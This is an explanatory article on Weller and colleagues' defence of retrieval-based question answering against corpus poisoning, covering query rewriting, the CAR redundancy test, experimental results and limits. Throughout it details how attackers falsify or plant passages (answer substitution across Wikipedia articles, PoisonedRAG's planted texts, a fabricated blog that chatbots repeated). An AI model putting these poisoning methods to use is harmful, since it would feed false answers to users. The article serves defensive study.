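# Defending question answering against disinformation: the method of Orion Weller, Benjamin Van Durme and colleagues

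## Poisoned sources and the attack the paper simulates

Open-domain question answering means answering a question from a large document collection without being given the right document. A search assistant that looks things up before it replies does a version of this task. When a large language model writes the reply from the retrieved documents, engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Either way, the answer depends on the documents, so anyone who can change them can try to change the answer. *Corpus poisoning* means deliberately planting or altering text in the searched collection so that the system answers wrongly.

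*Defending Against Disinformation Attacks in Open-Domain Question Answering* (Weller, Khan and colleagues, 2024) proposed one of the earliest defences. Its five authors, Orion Weller, Aleem Khan, Nathaniel Weir, Dawn Lawrie and Benjamin Van Durme, worked at Johns Hopkins University. They posted a first version in December 2022 with "Misinformation" in the title instead of "Disinformation". The later word fits better because disinformation is deliberate, and the paper models an attacker who falsifies pages on purpose. They finished the final version in February 2024 and published it that March as a short paper at EACL, the conference of the European Chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The defence rephrases the question to find other pages and favours answers that appear in many passages. Its usefulness depends on what the attacker can do, and the paper's attacker has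 an odd mix of strengths and weaknesses.

### From a question to an answer

The paper's example is the question of where Barack Obama was born. The collection is Wikipedia, cut into *passages* of about 100 words. Yikang Pan, Liangming Pan, Wenhu Chen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models*, counted 21 million such passages in a copy from December 2018.

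Two programs then produce the answer. The *retriever* finds passages that look relevant. One common retriever, DPR (dense passage retrieval), converts the question and every passage into lists of numbers and returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's, 100 of them in these experiments. The *reader* is a language model that writes the answer. The authors' main reader, Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD), processes each passage separately alongside the question, then combines the results to produce a short answer that can draw on all the passages. They also tested Atlas, at the time the strongest system on both of their question sets, which uses a different retriever and trains it together with the reader.

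Neither program checks whether a passage is true. The retriever ranks passages by similarity to the question, and a sentence that gives the wrong birthplace for Obama is about as similar as one that gives the correct birthplace.

A retriever normally searches an index, a processed copy of the pages from some earlier day. Weller and colleagues point out that text falsified before indexing keeps its effect until somebody indexes the page again. A Wikipedia volunteer may revert a malicious edit after ten minutes, but if the page was copied during that time, the system keeps using the false version.

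### What earlier attacks had shown

The tool for falsifying the text comes from *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021), which used it to test whether a reader model answers from the passage it is given or from its *parametric knowledge*, meaning what it learned in training. The tool starts from a question, its answer *a*, and a passage containing *a*. It classifies *a* as a person, date, number, organisation or location, draws another answer *a′* of the same type from the same dataset, and replaces every *a* in the passage with *a′*. In one example, the edited passage has the United States declaring war on Taiwan in April 1917, but the reader, asked whom the country fought, still answers Germany. A reader trained on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, rarely gave the planted answer more than half the time. Human graders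 called 84% of the edited passages fluent, compared with 98% of the originals.

Those readers received a single passage. Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, supplied up to 100, and most of the resistance disappeared. When they replaced the answer in every passage, the reader returned the original only about 2% of the time. When they replaced it in a random half of the passages that contained it, the reader gave the original answer 52% of the time and the planted one 25%.

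The effect depended heavily on which passages they altered. Changing the top-ranked quarter flipped about 30% of answers, while changing a random quarter flipped 8%. So the reader relies on a few passages near the top of the list and does not really count how many of the others support each answer. A defence that does count them can use information the reader misses.

Du, Bosselut and Manning (2022), in *Synthetic Disinformation Attacks on Automated Fact Verification Systems*, studied a related task, in which a system retrieves evidence and judges whether it supports or refutes a claim. They added ten machine-written articles per claim to the collection the system searched. On claims that the real evidence refuted or could not settle, one system's accuracy dropped from 73% to 29%. It still dropped to 35% when only one false sentence reached the system. Appending a paraphrase of the false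 claim to existing articles lowered accuracy to 33%. Weller and colleagues credit this work for their practice of poisoning whole pages, but their attack overwrites the true text, which Du and colleagues left in place beside the false sentence.

Two further studies attacked question answering directly. In *Attacking Open-domain Question Answering by Injecting Misinformation* (2021, revised 2023), Pan, Chen and colleagues mixed fake versions of real passages into a collection of a million passages. They measured exact match (EM), the percentage of answers that match an accepted answer string. Their best reader's score fell from 62.3 to 58.2 when crowd workers wrote the fakes without knowing the questions, and to 29.5 when a model generated fakes aimed at the answers to particular questions.

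The 2023 study by Yikang Pan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write one fake document per question. On Natural Questions, the fakes made up at most 0.02% of the collection, yet in the worst case they cut accuracy by 87% in relative terms. The document that did this only restated the false answer in ten phrasings. Pan and colleagues also tested a defence that splits the retrieved passages into groups, has the reader answer from each group, and takes the majority vote. Against the ten-phrasings document, voting raised EM from 23.7 to 29.0, compared with 37.1 on a clean collection, so it recovered less than half of the loss. In the 2022 version of their paper, Weller and colleagues wrote that there were "limited to no published efforts" at defence. By the final version, majority voting had been published as a defence, and they used it as their baseline.

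### The threat model

The simulated attack treats each question on its own and proceeds as follows.

1. The system retrieves 100 passages for the original question. The experimenters note which Wikipedia articles those passages come from.
2. They poison between 1 and 100 of these articles.
3. Throughout each poisoned article, they replace the correct answer with another entity of the same type, using the code from Longpre and colleagues. The edit covers the entire article, including passages that the retriever did not return.
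4. The system answers from the falsified text. If a rewritten question later leads to a passage from a poisoned article, the system gets the falsified version of that passage as well.

Because of the last rule, the defence can't find the correct answer simply by retrieving another passage from the same poisoned article. A rewritten question helps only if it retrieves articles the attacker left alone or moves a clean passage further up the list.

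The edits can be crude. One example in the paper uses a question about the first name of the singer Van Morrison, which is George. After the attack, the top passage calls him "Boutros Ghali Ivan 'Van' Morrison", born in Belfast in 1945, and the reader model answers "Boutros". A person would be suspicious of that passage. The substitution also misses any name for the answer that the dataset does not list, so correct information sometimes remains.

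The attacker edits articles, but the retriever returns passages, and one long article can supply several of the 100. A single edited article may therefore falsify many of the passages that the reader sees. By about 40 poisoned articles, the attack has usually reached all the retrieved passages it can, which implies an average of at least two or three passages per article. Raising the number to 50 or 100 changes little. Passages that never mention the answer stay as they were, since they contain nothing to replace. The effect differs between the two question sets because TriviaQA, which comes from trivia websites, has more passages containing the answer per question than Natural Questions, so the attacker has more to falsify. Weller and colleagues also tried poisoning retrieved passages directly and report similar results, with accuracy declining more slowly.

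To choose which articles to poison, the attacker must know the question, the correct answer, and which pages the retriever will return. Few real vandals have that information, and fewer still could change 40 Wikipedia articles and have all the changes survive until the next indexing. The settings with a handful of poisoned articles look like plausible vandalism, but those with the most are better read as a stress test.

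The attacker is otherwise quite passive. It does not write new pages or tune its wording to rank higher in the retriever's results. It also does not anticipate the defence, for instance by guessing the rewritten questions and poisoning the pages they would retrieve, so those pages stay clean unless the original question had already retrieved them. An attacker who writes new text for the purpose can do considerably more, but the experiments do not test the defence against one.

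Corpus poisoning differs from several similar problems. Researchers often test readers with distracting text, adding irrelevant sentences or rephrasing the question. In those tests the true fact is still in the documents and nothing contradicts it, so better filtering can help. Corpus poisoning changes the fact itself, and a relevance filter would keep the false passage. Poisoned training data alters what a model learns, and the effect lasts until somebody retrains the model, whereas corpus poisoning leaves the model unchanged and a fresh index of clean pages fixes it. An attacker can also hide instructions in a document, telling the model to ignore its user or to recommend a product. The falsified Wikipedia pages contain no instructions, only ordinary encyclopedia sentences that are wrong, so a scanner looking for suspicious commands would find nothing.

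### Whether such attacks happen

Weller and colleagues argue that their setting is realistic, mainly by citing Wikipedia vandalism that spread to other products. Vandals put critical text and inappropriate images on Donald Trump's page, and Apple's assistant Siri showed them to users. After the swimmer Chad le Clos lost a race, someone edited his page to say that he had "died at the hands of Michael Phelps". They add that people who run disinformation campaigns have political or economic reasons to pick famous subjects, which are also the subjects of most questions in the paper's two datasets.

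The examples show that false text travels from Wikipedia into answers, but most are pranks on a single page, so they are much better evidence for attacks that poison a few pages than for attacks that poison many. The focus on famous subjects also helps the defence, because many pages mention a famous person and most of those pages will still be right. The authors concede that their method will work less well for subjects that appear in fewer places.

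A more recent case closely resembles the attack the paper simulates. In August 2026 Google's search results falsely reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had died. According to InternetUA's *Пошук Google "вбив" CEO OpenAI* (2026), a Ukrainian report that traces back to Business Insider, someone had edited Altman's Wikipedia page at 9:47 Greenwich time to say that he had been killed. An editor corrected it at 10:29, and further vandalism followed. Google attributed the error to corrupted public sources. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, said that volunteers had reverted the malicious edits within 1 to 43 minutes, and cited this as evidence that its volunteer model works. That is a fair argument about Wikipedia's own readers, but the false report still reached people who searched on Google.

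Volunteers monitor Wikipedia, but other websites may have no such check. In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a blog post full of invented facts, including the claim that he was a great competitive hot dog eater. OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Google's AI Overviews soon repeated the post as fact. Anthropic's Claude did not treat it as fact, according to the part of Germain's article that the Namibian Sun (2026) reprinted. Some chatbots said the post might be a joke, so Germain added the words "this is not satire", and for a while they seemed to take it more seriously. Gizmodo later found that Google and ChatGPT had stopped repeating the claim.

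Germain's trick is a kind of corpus poisoning that the paper does not simulate. He wrote a new page on a subject that no other page discussed, so rewriting the question would not have turned up a correct answer elsewhere. Obama's birthplace is a much harder target because other pages give the correct answer.

Planted text does not always work. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers posted about invented topics on sites that AI search tools tend to cite. Four tools picked up one made-up concept within a week, but most of the other topics were not picked up. State propaganda was even less effective in a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. They built queries from false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign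 propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories. The AI summaries that appear above ordinary search results did less well.

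## How the defence uses rewritten questions and repeated answers

A vandal who falsifies Barack Obama's Wikipedia article may well leave his mother's article alone, and her article also mentions where he was born. Weller and colleagues' defence relies on this kind of overlap. In a step they call *query augmentation*, a language model writes new questions that should have the same answer as the original, and the retriever uses them to look for other pages. They then test each answer with Confidence from Answer Redundancy (CAR), which counts how many of the retrieved passages contain it. The full procedure, the *redundancy method*, uses CAR to decide whether to keep the original answer or take a vote.

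### Ten new questions

For each question, Weller and colleagues prompted GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, to write ten "wildly diverse" questions that use different words but have the same answer. The retriever then fetched 100 passages for each new question, as it did for the original.

A rewritten question should have the same answer as the original but a different meaning, so that it leads to different pages. For example, "Where was Obama born?" can become a question about where Ann Dunham, Obama's mother, had her first child. A paraphrase such as "What is Obama's birthplace?" will mostly lead to the same pages as the original question, including any that the attacker has edited.

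Augmentation also differs from query expansion, an older search technique. In *Query Expansion in the Age of Pre-trained and Large Language Models*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) define expansion as adding terms to a query or changing their weights so that it matches more of the relevant documents. A search for "heart attack" might also look for "myocardial infarction". Expansion still produces a single query, while augmentation produces ten separate questions, some narrower than the original, and keeps their results apart.

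Pseudo-relevance feedback, a common form of query expansion, would be risky here because it treats the top results for the original query as relevant and takes new search terms from them. If an attacker has poisoned those results, the false text influences the next search. GPT-3 receives only the question, so the poisoned pages cannot influence its rewrites.

The rewriting depends on what GPT-3 has learned about the subject from its training data, though. It can't write a question about Ann Dunham unless it has learned that she was Obama's mother. The defence therefore uses GPT-3's parametric knowledge to choose where to look, but still takes the answer from the retrieved passages. For an obscure subject, GPT-3 may not have learned any related facts, and its new questions could be paraphrases or questions about something else.

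The paper gives the model's name only as davinci-002, which makes the experiment hard to repeat exactly. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for a model with that name. The authors may instead have used text-davinci-002. A reply in the OpenAI developer forum thread *How can I use text-davinci-002 in a Playground (or similar) environment?* gave that model's shutdown date as 4 January 2024. The rest of the method doesn't depend on this particular model, so another one could write the questions.

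### New passages, original question

Once the search returns new passages, the reader could answer either the new question or the original one. Weller and colleagues tried both on development data, a set of questions kept apart from the final test, and the original question worked better. So the method uses the rewritten questions only to find passages.

The paper's examples suggest why it helps to have the reader answer the original question rather than the rewrites. Some rewrites of a question about Picasso are about different facts, such as his age or the cause of his death. If the reader answered those, even a correct answer could be useless in the vote. When the reader answers the original question, a bad rewrite does less damage. It may bring in less relevant passages, but they are probably still about Picasso, and some may contain the right answer.

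The idea of combining several searches dates back to at least 2001, when Brill, Lin and colleagues described a Microsoft system in *Data-Intensive Question Answering*. The system sent several versions of a question to Google and requested the top 100 pages for each. It collected short word sequences from the page summaries and added up each sequence's score across the summaries containing it, giving more weight to sequences found by precise queries than to those found by loose ones.

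That system was designed to handle honest mistakes and awkward wording, not an attacker. Its rewriting rules turned "When was Abraham Lincoln born?" into "Abraham Lincoln was born on", which helped find sentences that state the date in that form. The rules were not meant to find pages about other people. The system also used its score to choose the answer, whereas in the later method the reader chooses an answer and CAR only checks whether enough passages contain it.

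### How CAR decides

Let *P* be the set of passages that the retriever returned and *a* the answer that the reader gave. Define

*n*(*a*, *P*) = the number of different passages in *P* that contain the string *a*.

CAR accepts the answer if *n*(*a*, *P*) > *k* and rejects it otherwise. Weller and colleagues set *k* to 5 after tuning it on development data, so an answer must appear in at least six passages to be accepted.

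Each passage counts once, however often it repeats the answer. The document of ten phrasings that Yikang Pan and colleagues used would therefore add only one to the count if it fitted into one passage.

CAR counts passages from the same article separately, so two or three poisoned articles could be enough to push a false answer over the threshold. It treats six passages from one article the same as six passages from six different articles, although the latter are much better evidence.

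CAR can also undercount because it only matches strings. If the reader answers "John F. Kennedy", a passage that says only "JFK" is not counted. Brill and colleagues had met this problem earlier, when they merged answers from two versions of their system and exact matching failed to connect "redwood trees" with "redwoods". They compared word stems instead, which solves that case but would not link "JFK" to "Kennedy". The answer "Amazon River" also misses passages that say only "the Amazon", which the answer "Amazon" would match, so the shorter version of an answer will clear the threshold more easily.

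String matching can also overcount. In the Van Morrison example, where the correct first name is George, a retrieved passage about George Harrison would count as support. The planted name, Boutros, would rarely match by accident, so the error favours the correct answer here, but it would favour the attacker if the planted name were common. String matching also ignores what a passage says about the answer. Brill and colleagues give the example of a text saying that John *thinks* Andrew Jackson killed Lincoln. Even a passage that debunks a false answer would count as support for it.

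Weller and colleagues state that CAR gives a yes or a no, not a calibrated probability. With a calibrated score, about 70% of the answers rated at 70% would be correct. CAR treats an answer found in six passages exactly like one found in sixty. Earlier, in *A Probabilistic Model of Redundancy in Information Extraction*, Downey, Etzioni and Soderland (2005) estimated how likely an extracted fact was to be correct from how often it appeared. CAR is much simpler and is used only to decide whether to look further.

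The right threshold also depends on the collection. Brill and colleagues found that, in a collection of fewer than a million documents, only 138 of that year's competition questions had ten or more documents with a correct answer. A threshold of five would reject many correct answers there because the facts are rarely repeated. Anyone using the method on a collection other than Wikipedia would need to tune *k* again.

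### The full procedure

The redundancy method can be written in a few lines. Here *q* is the original question, and `count` is the function *n* defined above.

```
P = retrieve(q)                  # 100 passages
a = read(q, P)
if count(a, P) > 5:
    return a                     # CAR accepts the original answer

votes = []
for r in rewrite(q, 10):         # ten new questions
    P_r = retrieve(r)            # 100 passages for each
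    a_r = read(q, P_r)           # the reader still answers q
    if count(a_r, P_r) > 5:
        votes.append(a_r)

return most_common(votes)        # no stated rule if votes is empty or tied
```

If CAR accepts the answer to the original question, the method returns it without using the other ten answers, even if all ten disagree with it. This makes sense when most questions are unpoisoned, because the original question is usually the best way to find its own answer. However, if CAR accepts a false answer to the original question, the other ten can't correct it.

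The paper doesn't specify what to do if CAR rejects the original answer and all ten others. A developer could return the original answer anyway, take a plain majority vote or have the system decline to answer. Exact match gives no credit for declining, so a system built to score well on it would always guess. A medical search tool might reasonably decline instead. The paper also doesn't give a rule for ties.

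If the vote also compares exact strings, different wordings of the correct answer can split the correct votes. Suppose three answers are "Panthers", two are "Amazon" and two are "Amazon River". "Panthers" wins, although four of the seven answers are correct. *SMSR* (2026) calls this the consistent minority effect and describes it in a different setting, where an attacker poisons an AI agent's stored memory. The honest replies there were different phrasings of "I don't know". Names and dates can be phrased in fewer ways, so the effect should be weaker in question answering, but it still favours the attacker because planted text tends to use one wording.

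### The Stafford case with invented numbers

One of the paper's cases is about Ed Stafford, the explorer who walked the length of the Amazon. The correct answer is "Amazon", but the poisoned text leads the reader model to answer "Panthers". The counts below are invented to illustrate the method.

Suppose that "Panthers" appears in 3 of the 100 passages retrieved for the original question. Three is not more than five, so CAR rejects it and the method turns to the ten rewritten questions, with these results:

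| Reader's answer | Rewritten questions leading to it | Passages containing it, per question | CAR | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panthers | 5 | 2 to 5 | rejects | 0 |
| Amazon | 4 | 9 to 31 | accepts | 4 |
| Nile | 1 | 7 | accepts | 1 |

A plain majority vote would return "Panthers", five to four. In half of the searches, the reader still takes its answer from a few poisoned passages near the top of the list, but there are too few of them for the answer to pass CAR. Once those answers are removed from the vote, "Amazon" wins four to one.

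Suppose instead that "Panthers" appears in 12 of the original passages, perhaps because the attacker edited two long articles. Twelve is more than five, so CAR accepts the answer and the method returns "Panthers". The method never gets to the four searches that would have produced "Amazon". An attacker who knows the rule can aim for this result.

Raising *k* to 12 would have stopped this attack. It would also reject every correct answer that appears in between 6 and 12 passages and send those questions to the vote. Some would still be answered correctly, but others would be answered wrongly, including questions that nobody had attacked. No value of *k* avoids this trade-off, since some correct answers appear in fewer passages than some planted ones.

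### When a rewrite only changes the order

In the real Stafford case, unlike the invented one, the rewritten question only changed the order of the two documents that mattered. Weller and colleagues note that both were already in the top three for the original question.

Similarly, a rewritten question about Van Morrison returned the page for a biography by a writer named Turner above the poisoned "Boutros" page.

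These cases show that the original search had sometimes already found the right answer, but the reader used the wrong passage. Rewritten questions therefore don't help only by finding clean pages that the original search missed. Chen, Zhang and Choi had likewise found that readers rely on top-ranked passages. Changing the order of the passages may be enough to change the reader's answer, though two hand-picked cases can't show how often this happens. Each rewrite also changes which other passages are in the list of 100, and those may also have affected the answer.

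CAR's count for each answer stays the same if a rewritten question retrieves the same 100 passages in a different order. The new order can help the reader switch from "Panthers" to "Amazon", but "Amazon" must still appear in six passages before it gets a vote. If the attacker has falsified every retrieved passage that contained the correct answer, reordering can't help, and the defence needs to retrieve a page from outside the original results.

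### Cost and rejected variants

The defence requires no changes to the retriever or the reader, and no retraining, so Weller and colleagues could apply it to both Fusion-in-Decoder and Atlas. Each question does require an extra call to a language model to write the ten new questions, then up to ten more retrievals and ten more readings. When a question goes through the whole procedure, the reader processes as many as 1,100 passages instead of 100.

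Not every question needs all eleven readings. A developer can run CAR on the original answer first and generate new questions only if CAR rejects it, as in the pseudocode above. If CAR rejects a share *s* of the original answers, the average question needs 1 + 10*s* readings. If CAR rejected 30%, for example, the average would be four. The average rises during an attack, because poisoning makes CAR reject more answers. The ten extra searches don't depend on one another, so a system with enough hardware can run them at the same time to keep the delay short.

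The majority-vote defence from the 2023 Pan study searches only once, so it needs less retrieval but can't reach a clean page that the first search missed. Weller and colleagues also tried other ways to resolve disagreements between the answers, but dropped them. Comparing their method with plain majority voting over the augmented questions shows how much the CAR filter adds.

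## What the experiments found

Weller and colleagues tested the redundancy method on two question sets with two reader models, poisoning between 1 and 100 articles per question. In its best setting, the method scored 19.4 points higher on exact match than an undefended system, but it still answered two-thirds of the questions incorrectly.

### Questions, readers and scoring

The questions came from Natural Questions and TriviaQA. The poisoning code from Longpre and colleagues works only when the answer is a named entity, a date or a number, so the experiments excluded questions about why something happened. Weller and colleagues used half of the data for tuning and the other half for testing.

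The readers, FiD and Atlas-XL, were strong systems at the time but are now outdated. Their developers trained them to give short answers from Wikipedia passages, whereas the search assistants of 2026 run on much larger general-purpose models.

The experiments compare four strategies:

- *Original* keeps the answer to the original question, which amounts to having no defence.
- *Random* picks one rewritten question and uses the answer it leads to.
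- *Majority vote* takes the most common answer across the rewritten questions.
- *Redundancy* is the full method, with CAR deciding when to vote and which answers count.

All the methods except *original* can run on either the new passages that the rewritten questions retrieve or the 100 original passages. With the original passages, the reader model presumably answers the rewritten questions, because reading the same question and passages ten times would give the same answer each time.

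Weller and colleagues scored only the questions that the system had answered correctly before the attack, as Longpre and colleagues had. An undefended system therefore scores 100% with no poisoning, and a score of 50% means the attack made half of those answers wrong.

Scoring only the questions a reader answered correctly before the attack isolates the damage, but it also makes the gains look larger than they would on an ordinary test. If a reader normally gets 60% of all questions right, a gain of 19.4 points on this scale equals about 12 points overall. The filter can also hide a benefit by excluding answers that were already wrong before the attack, which a rewritten question might fix. Pan and colleagues avoided both problems in their 2021 study by scoring every question and listing each reader's result on a clean collection beside its results on polluted ones.

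### Gains under light and heavy poisoning

The table gives exact match as a percentage of the questions the system originally answered correctly. For Atlas, it gives only the largest gain at any poisoning level.

| Reader and questions | Poisoned articles | No defence | Majority vote, new passages | Redundancy, new passages | Gain over no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD, Natural Questions | 1 | 50.1 | 49.4 | 63.9 | 13.8 |
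| FiD, TriviaQA | 100 | 13.8 | 28.9 | 33.2 | 19.4 |
| Atlas, Natural Questions | best case | – | – | – | 14.7 |
| Atlas, TriviaQA | best case | – | – | – | 18.8 |

The first few poisoned articles do most of the damage. On Natural Questions, one poisoned article halves the number of questions FiD answers correctly, and five reduce its score without the defense to 17.5. Attacks this small are the closest to real vandalism.

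The defence recovers less than half of the accuracy lost to the attack. With one poisoned article on Natural Questions, it recovers 13.8 of the 49.9 percentage points lost, or 28%. With 100 poisoned articles on TriviaQA, it recovers 19.4 of 86.2, or 23%. The paper's abstract describes gains of "nearly 20% exact match across varying levels of data poisoning". That figure is the largest gain, measured in percentage points.

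Atlas scores higher than FiD under attack. Both readers start from 100 by construction, so Atlas must have lost fewer of its right answers. Weller and colleagues take the Atlas results as a sign that the method will keep working with newer and better models. The similar gains for the two readers support that a little, but the readers are themselves similar, since Atlas also combines its passages the way FiD does. A better reader is also not necessarily more resistant to attack. When Pan and colleagues aimed fake passages at particular questions, their strongest and weakest readers both kept about 47% of their clean scores.

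### What CAR adds and what new passages add

With one poisoned article, retrieving new passages does not help on its own. Majority voting over them scores 49.4, slightly below the 50.1 for the system with no defense. The vote corrects some answers but spoils about as many, probably because it discards the answer to the original question, which was still right half of the time, and replaces it with answers from searches that are often less relevant.

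Adding CAR brings the score to 63.9, so at this level CAR does nearly all of the work.

The method does just as well here without any new passages. Running redundancy on the original 100 gives 65.3. With only one article falsified, the correct answer is often still in those passages, as it was in the real Stafford case.

This fits badly with the paper's own account. Weller and colleagues write that strategies using new passages outperform those using the original ones, and that this confirms the intuition behind the method. They also put the gain on Natural Questions at up to 14 points, but the tables in the published version show gains of up to 17.2 points with the original passages. They therefore understate their result on this dataset for the strategies that don't need to search for other pages.

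The pattern reverses under heavy poisoning. With 100 poisoned articles on TriviaQA, majority voting over new passages raises FiD's score from 13.8 to 28.9, and CAR adds another 4.3 points. Hardly any of the original passages still contain the correct answer at this level of poisoning, so retrieving other pages helps.

The headline figure of 19.4 points is the sum of those two gains, because it compares the full method with no defense. A developer whose system already searched with rewritten questions and took a vote would gain 4.3 points by adding CAR.

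CAR probably contributes less under heavy poisoning because false answers start to pass its test. In the paper's plots, the average number of falsified passages among the 100 retrieved rises towards roughly 14 on Natural Questions and 25 on TriviaQA. If the attack puts the same false answer in every passage it falsifies for a question, that answer will often appear in enough passages for CAR to accept it.

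Weller and colleagues also tried some variants that they dropped. Using CAR to filter the vote, without first checking whether to keep the original answer, did consistently worse than the full method. Giving the original answer one vote in a plain majority changed almost nothing. Comparing CAR's counts for the original and rewritten questions did much worse. They give no scores for these variants, but the results suggest that a good part of the benefit comes from keeping a well-supported original answer, and not only from filtering the vote.

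### How well CAR separates right from wrong

On Natural Questions with one poisoned article, answers that CAR accepted were right about 65 percentage points more often than answers it rejected, a very large gap for a test that only counts strings.

Roughly a fifth or more of the accepted answers must still have been wrong, because the scale on the plot of this result stops at 80%.

The gap also allows a rough estimate of how often CAR uses a vote. If accepted answers were right 80% of the time and rejected ones 15%, CAR must have accepted about 54% of the answers to produce the overall score of 50.1. If both rates were ten points lower, it must have accepted about 69%. In these two cases, between 31% and 46% of questions would go to a vote, and the average question would need between four and six readings instead of eleven.

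On the same assumptions, CAR accepts a wrong original answer for between 11% and 21% of all questions. The full method got 36% wrong, so the other errors, possibly the majority, happened at the vote. A better test for accepting the original answer would therefore fix only some of the errors.

Weller, Van Durme and colleagues ran this check only at the lightest poisoning level. If false answers do pass the test more often as the attacker edits more articles, the gap should be smaller at 100 articles.

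### One extra question or ten

More rewritten questions gave better results, but the first one mattered most. On Natural Questions with five poisoned articles, the score was 17.5 without a defense and between about 26.5 and 29.5 with the redundancy method, depending on the number of rewritten questions. The first rewritten question therefore added at least 9 points, and the other nine added at most 3 more. The caption and appendix of the published version give different settings for this experiment. In the May 2023 version, both give five articles on Natural Questions.

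Weller and colleagues suggest that using more than ten rewritten questions might improve results further. They also say that a developer who cares about cost can use just one, which is probably the more useful lesson. With one rewritten question, the system searches and reads a second time when CAR gives the first answer low confidence, so there is no real vote.

Almost all of the rewritten questions retrieved at least 20 passages that the original question had not, and many retrieved a completely different set of 100. This happened even though GPT-3's rewrites were often similar to the original, despite the instruction to write "wildly diverse" questions. One rewrite of "When was the last time anyone was on the moon?" was "When was the last time a human was on the moon?". A new passage is not necessarily useful, since it may not mention the answer.

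### Why some answers survive full poisoning

An undefended FiD still gets 13.8% of the TriviaQA questions right when the attacker has poisoned 100 articles. Weller and colleagues checked 20 of these correct answers by hand to find out why.

In 65% of the cases, the correct answer appeared nowhere in the passages, so the reader must have used its parametric knowledge. These were mostly easy questions, such as which country Dubrovnik is in. In the other 35%, the attack had missed an alias of the answer. For example, the accepted answers to a question about which dance craze was named after a city in South Carolina included "The Charleston" and "Charleston dance" but not "Charleston". The attack therefore left "Charleston" in the text, and FiD gave it as its answer. The scorer accepted it, presumably because exact match ignores a leading "The".

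So the 13.8 is weak evidence of how well the reader can tell true passages from false ones, because it comes from memory and from gaps in the attack. With only twenty cases, the true share for memory could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 85%.

If the reader gives an answer from memory and no passage contains it, the answer has a count of zero and CAR rejects it, however confident the reader is. The answer can return only if a rewritten question leads to at least six passages that contain it. A plain majority vote would keep the remembered answer if the reader gave it often enough. Rejecting remembered answers may be another reason why CAR adds so little at 100 articles.

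The problem could grow with larger readers. Longpre and colleagues tested versions of the language model T5 from 60 million to 11 billion parameters and found that the larger ones gave the memorised answer more often when a passage contradicted it. A larger reader would therefore resist the attack better without CAR, but CAR would discard more of its correct answers.

The edits did not always work. Longpre and colleagues asked people to mark the answer in a passage, and people marked the planted answer in 82% of edited passages, compared with 91% who marked the right answer in untouched ones. So a more careful attacker could do somewhat more damage than these experiments suggest.

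### The missing score on clean data

The paper doesn't report how much accuracy the defence loses when nobody is attacking. A developer deciding whether to install it would want to know this, since most of the time there is no attack. The tables start at one poisoned article. The horizontal axis of the main plots starts at zero, but the vertical axis stops at 80%, and an undefended system with no poisoning would score 100%.

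On the questions scored here, the cost can't be negative, because every answer was right to begin with. Let *r* be the share of these right answers that CAR rejects on clean data, and *v* the share of the rejected questions that the vote then gets right. The clean score is

100 × (1 − *r*(1 − *v*)).

For example, if CAR rejected 20% and the vote recovered the correct answer for three-quarters of those, the score would be 95. The loss in accuracy could be trivial or serious, depending on the real values of *r* and *v*. The method might even improve accuracy across all questions, including those the system first got wrong.

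The May 2023 version adds to the confusion. In it, Weller and colleagues write that scores on Natural Questions are lower than on TriviaQA "even with no poisoning". Under their scoring rule, the undefended scores on the two datasets would be identical without poisoning. They may have meant ordinary accuracy, before the filter.

In the published version, Weller and colleagues also repeated the experiment using Vicuna, an open chat model, instead of GPT-3 to rewrite the questions. The undefended system never uses the rewritten questions, so its scores should be the same in both sets of tables, but they differ by up to about 3 points. Differences of that size elsewhere in the results may therefore mean little.

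With one poisoned article, majority voting trails no defence by 0.7 points, and scores on new and original passages differ by 1.4 points. Both differences are therefore too small to read much into. The 4.3 points that CAR adds at 100 articles are not far above the noise either, although strategies within one table probably share the same run, so comparing them is more reliable than comparing scores across tables. The gains of 14 to 19 points over no defence are much too large to be noise of this kind.

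### Limits that the authors state

Weller and colleagues limit their claim to factual questions about popular subjects, where they expect a large collection to contain more evidence for the correct answer than for any false one. They did not test obscure subjects, which they leave to future work. They also warn that the method can do very little when the search finds no correct text.

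## When repetition is evidence of truth

The defence of Weller and colleagues rests on a short argument:

1. Many passages state a correct fact.
2. An attacker can falsify only some of them.
3. Questions in other words lead to passages that the attacker left alone.
4. The answer with the most support among the retrieved passages is therefore probably correct.

Weller, Van Durme and colleagues hypothesize that, for factual questions in large collections, "there will generally be more evidence for the correct answer than for incorrect ones".

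The hypothesis compares the support for different answers, but CAR counts only the passages that contain the reader's own answer. If 6 of the 100 passages contain "Panthers", 40 contain "Amazon", and the reader answers "Panthers", CAR accepts that answer despite its weaker support, so the defence can fail even when the argument behind it is right.

### Facts that many passages state

Obama's birthplace fits the argument well, and extra correct texts do seem to help in general. In the 2025 study *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, adding correct texts to the collection weakened most attacks, though not all.

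The argument is weaker for obscure facts and for facts that have just changed. On the day a company replaces its chief executive, nearly every page still names the old one. Counting passages then favours the outdated answer, and the one correct page is hard to distinguish from vandalism. A developer could fix this by trusting newer pages more, but attackers can exploit that. The tests in *Cordon-MAS* (2026) include an attack that presents the false claim as an update.

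### A few planted texts among millions

In *PoisonedRAG* (2024, presented at USENIX Security 2025), Zou, Geng and colleagues tested an attacker who adds new text instead of editing existing text. They planted five texts per question in a collection of about 2.7 million. With Google's PaLM 2 writing the answers, the system gave the attacker's chosen answer to 97% of the targeted questions from the Natural Questions dataset. This percentage, called the *attack success rate*, was still 95% in a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages.

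Five texts are a negligible part of either collection, but through them an attacker can control nearly everything the reader sees. This system retrieved only five passages per question, and in the smaller collection about 96% of them were the attacker's.

Zou and colleagues also cite an estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. The low percentage is not reassuring, because an attacker chooses the pages that answer the question rather than editing at random.

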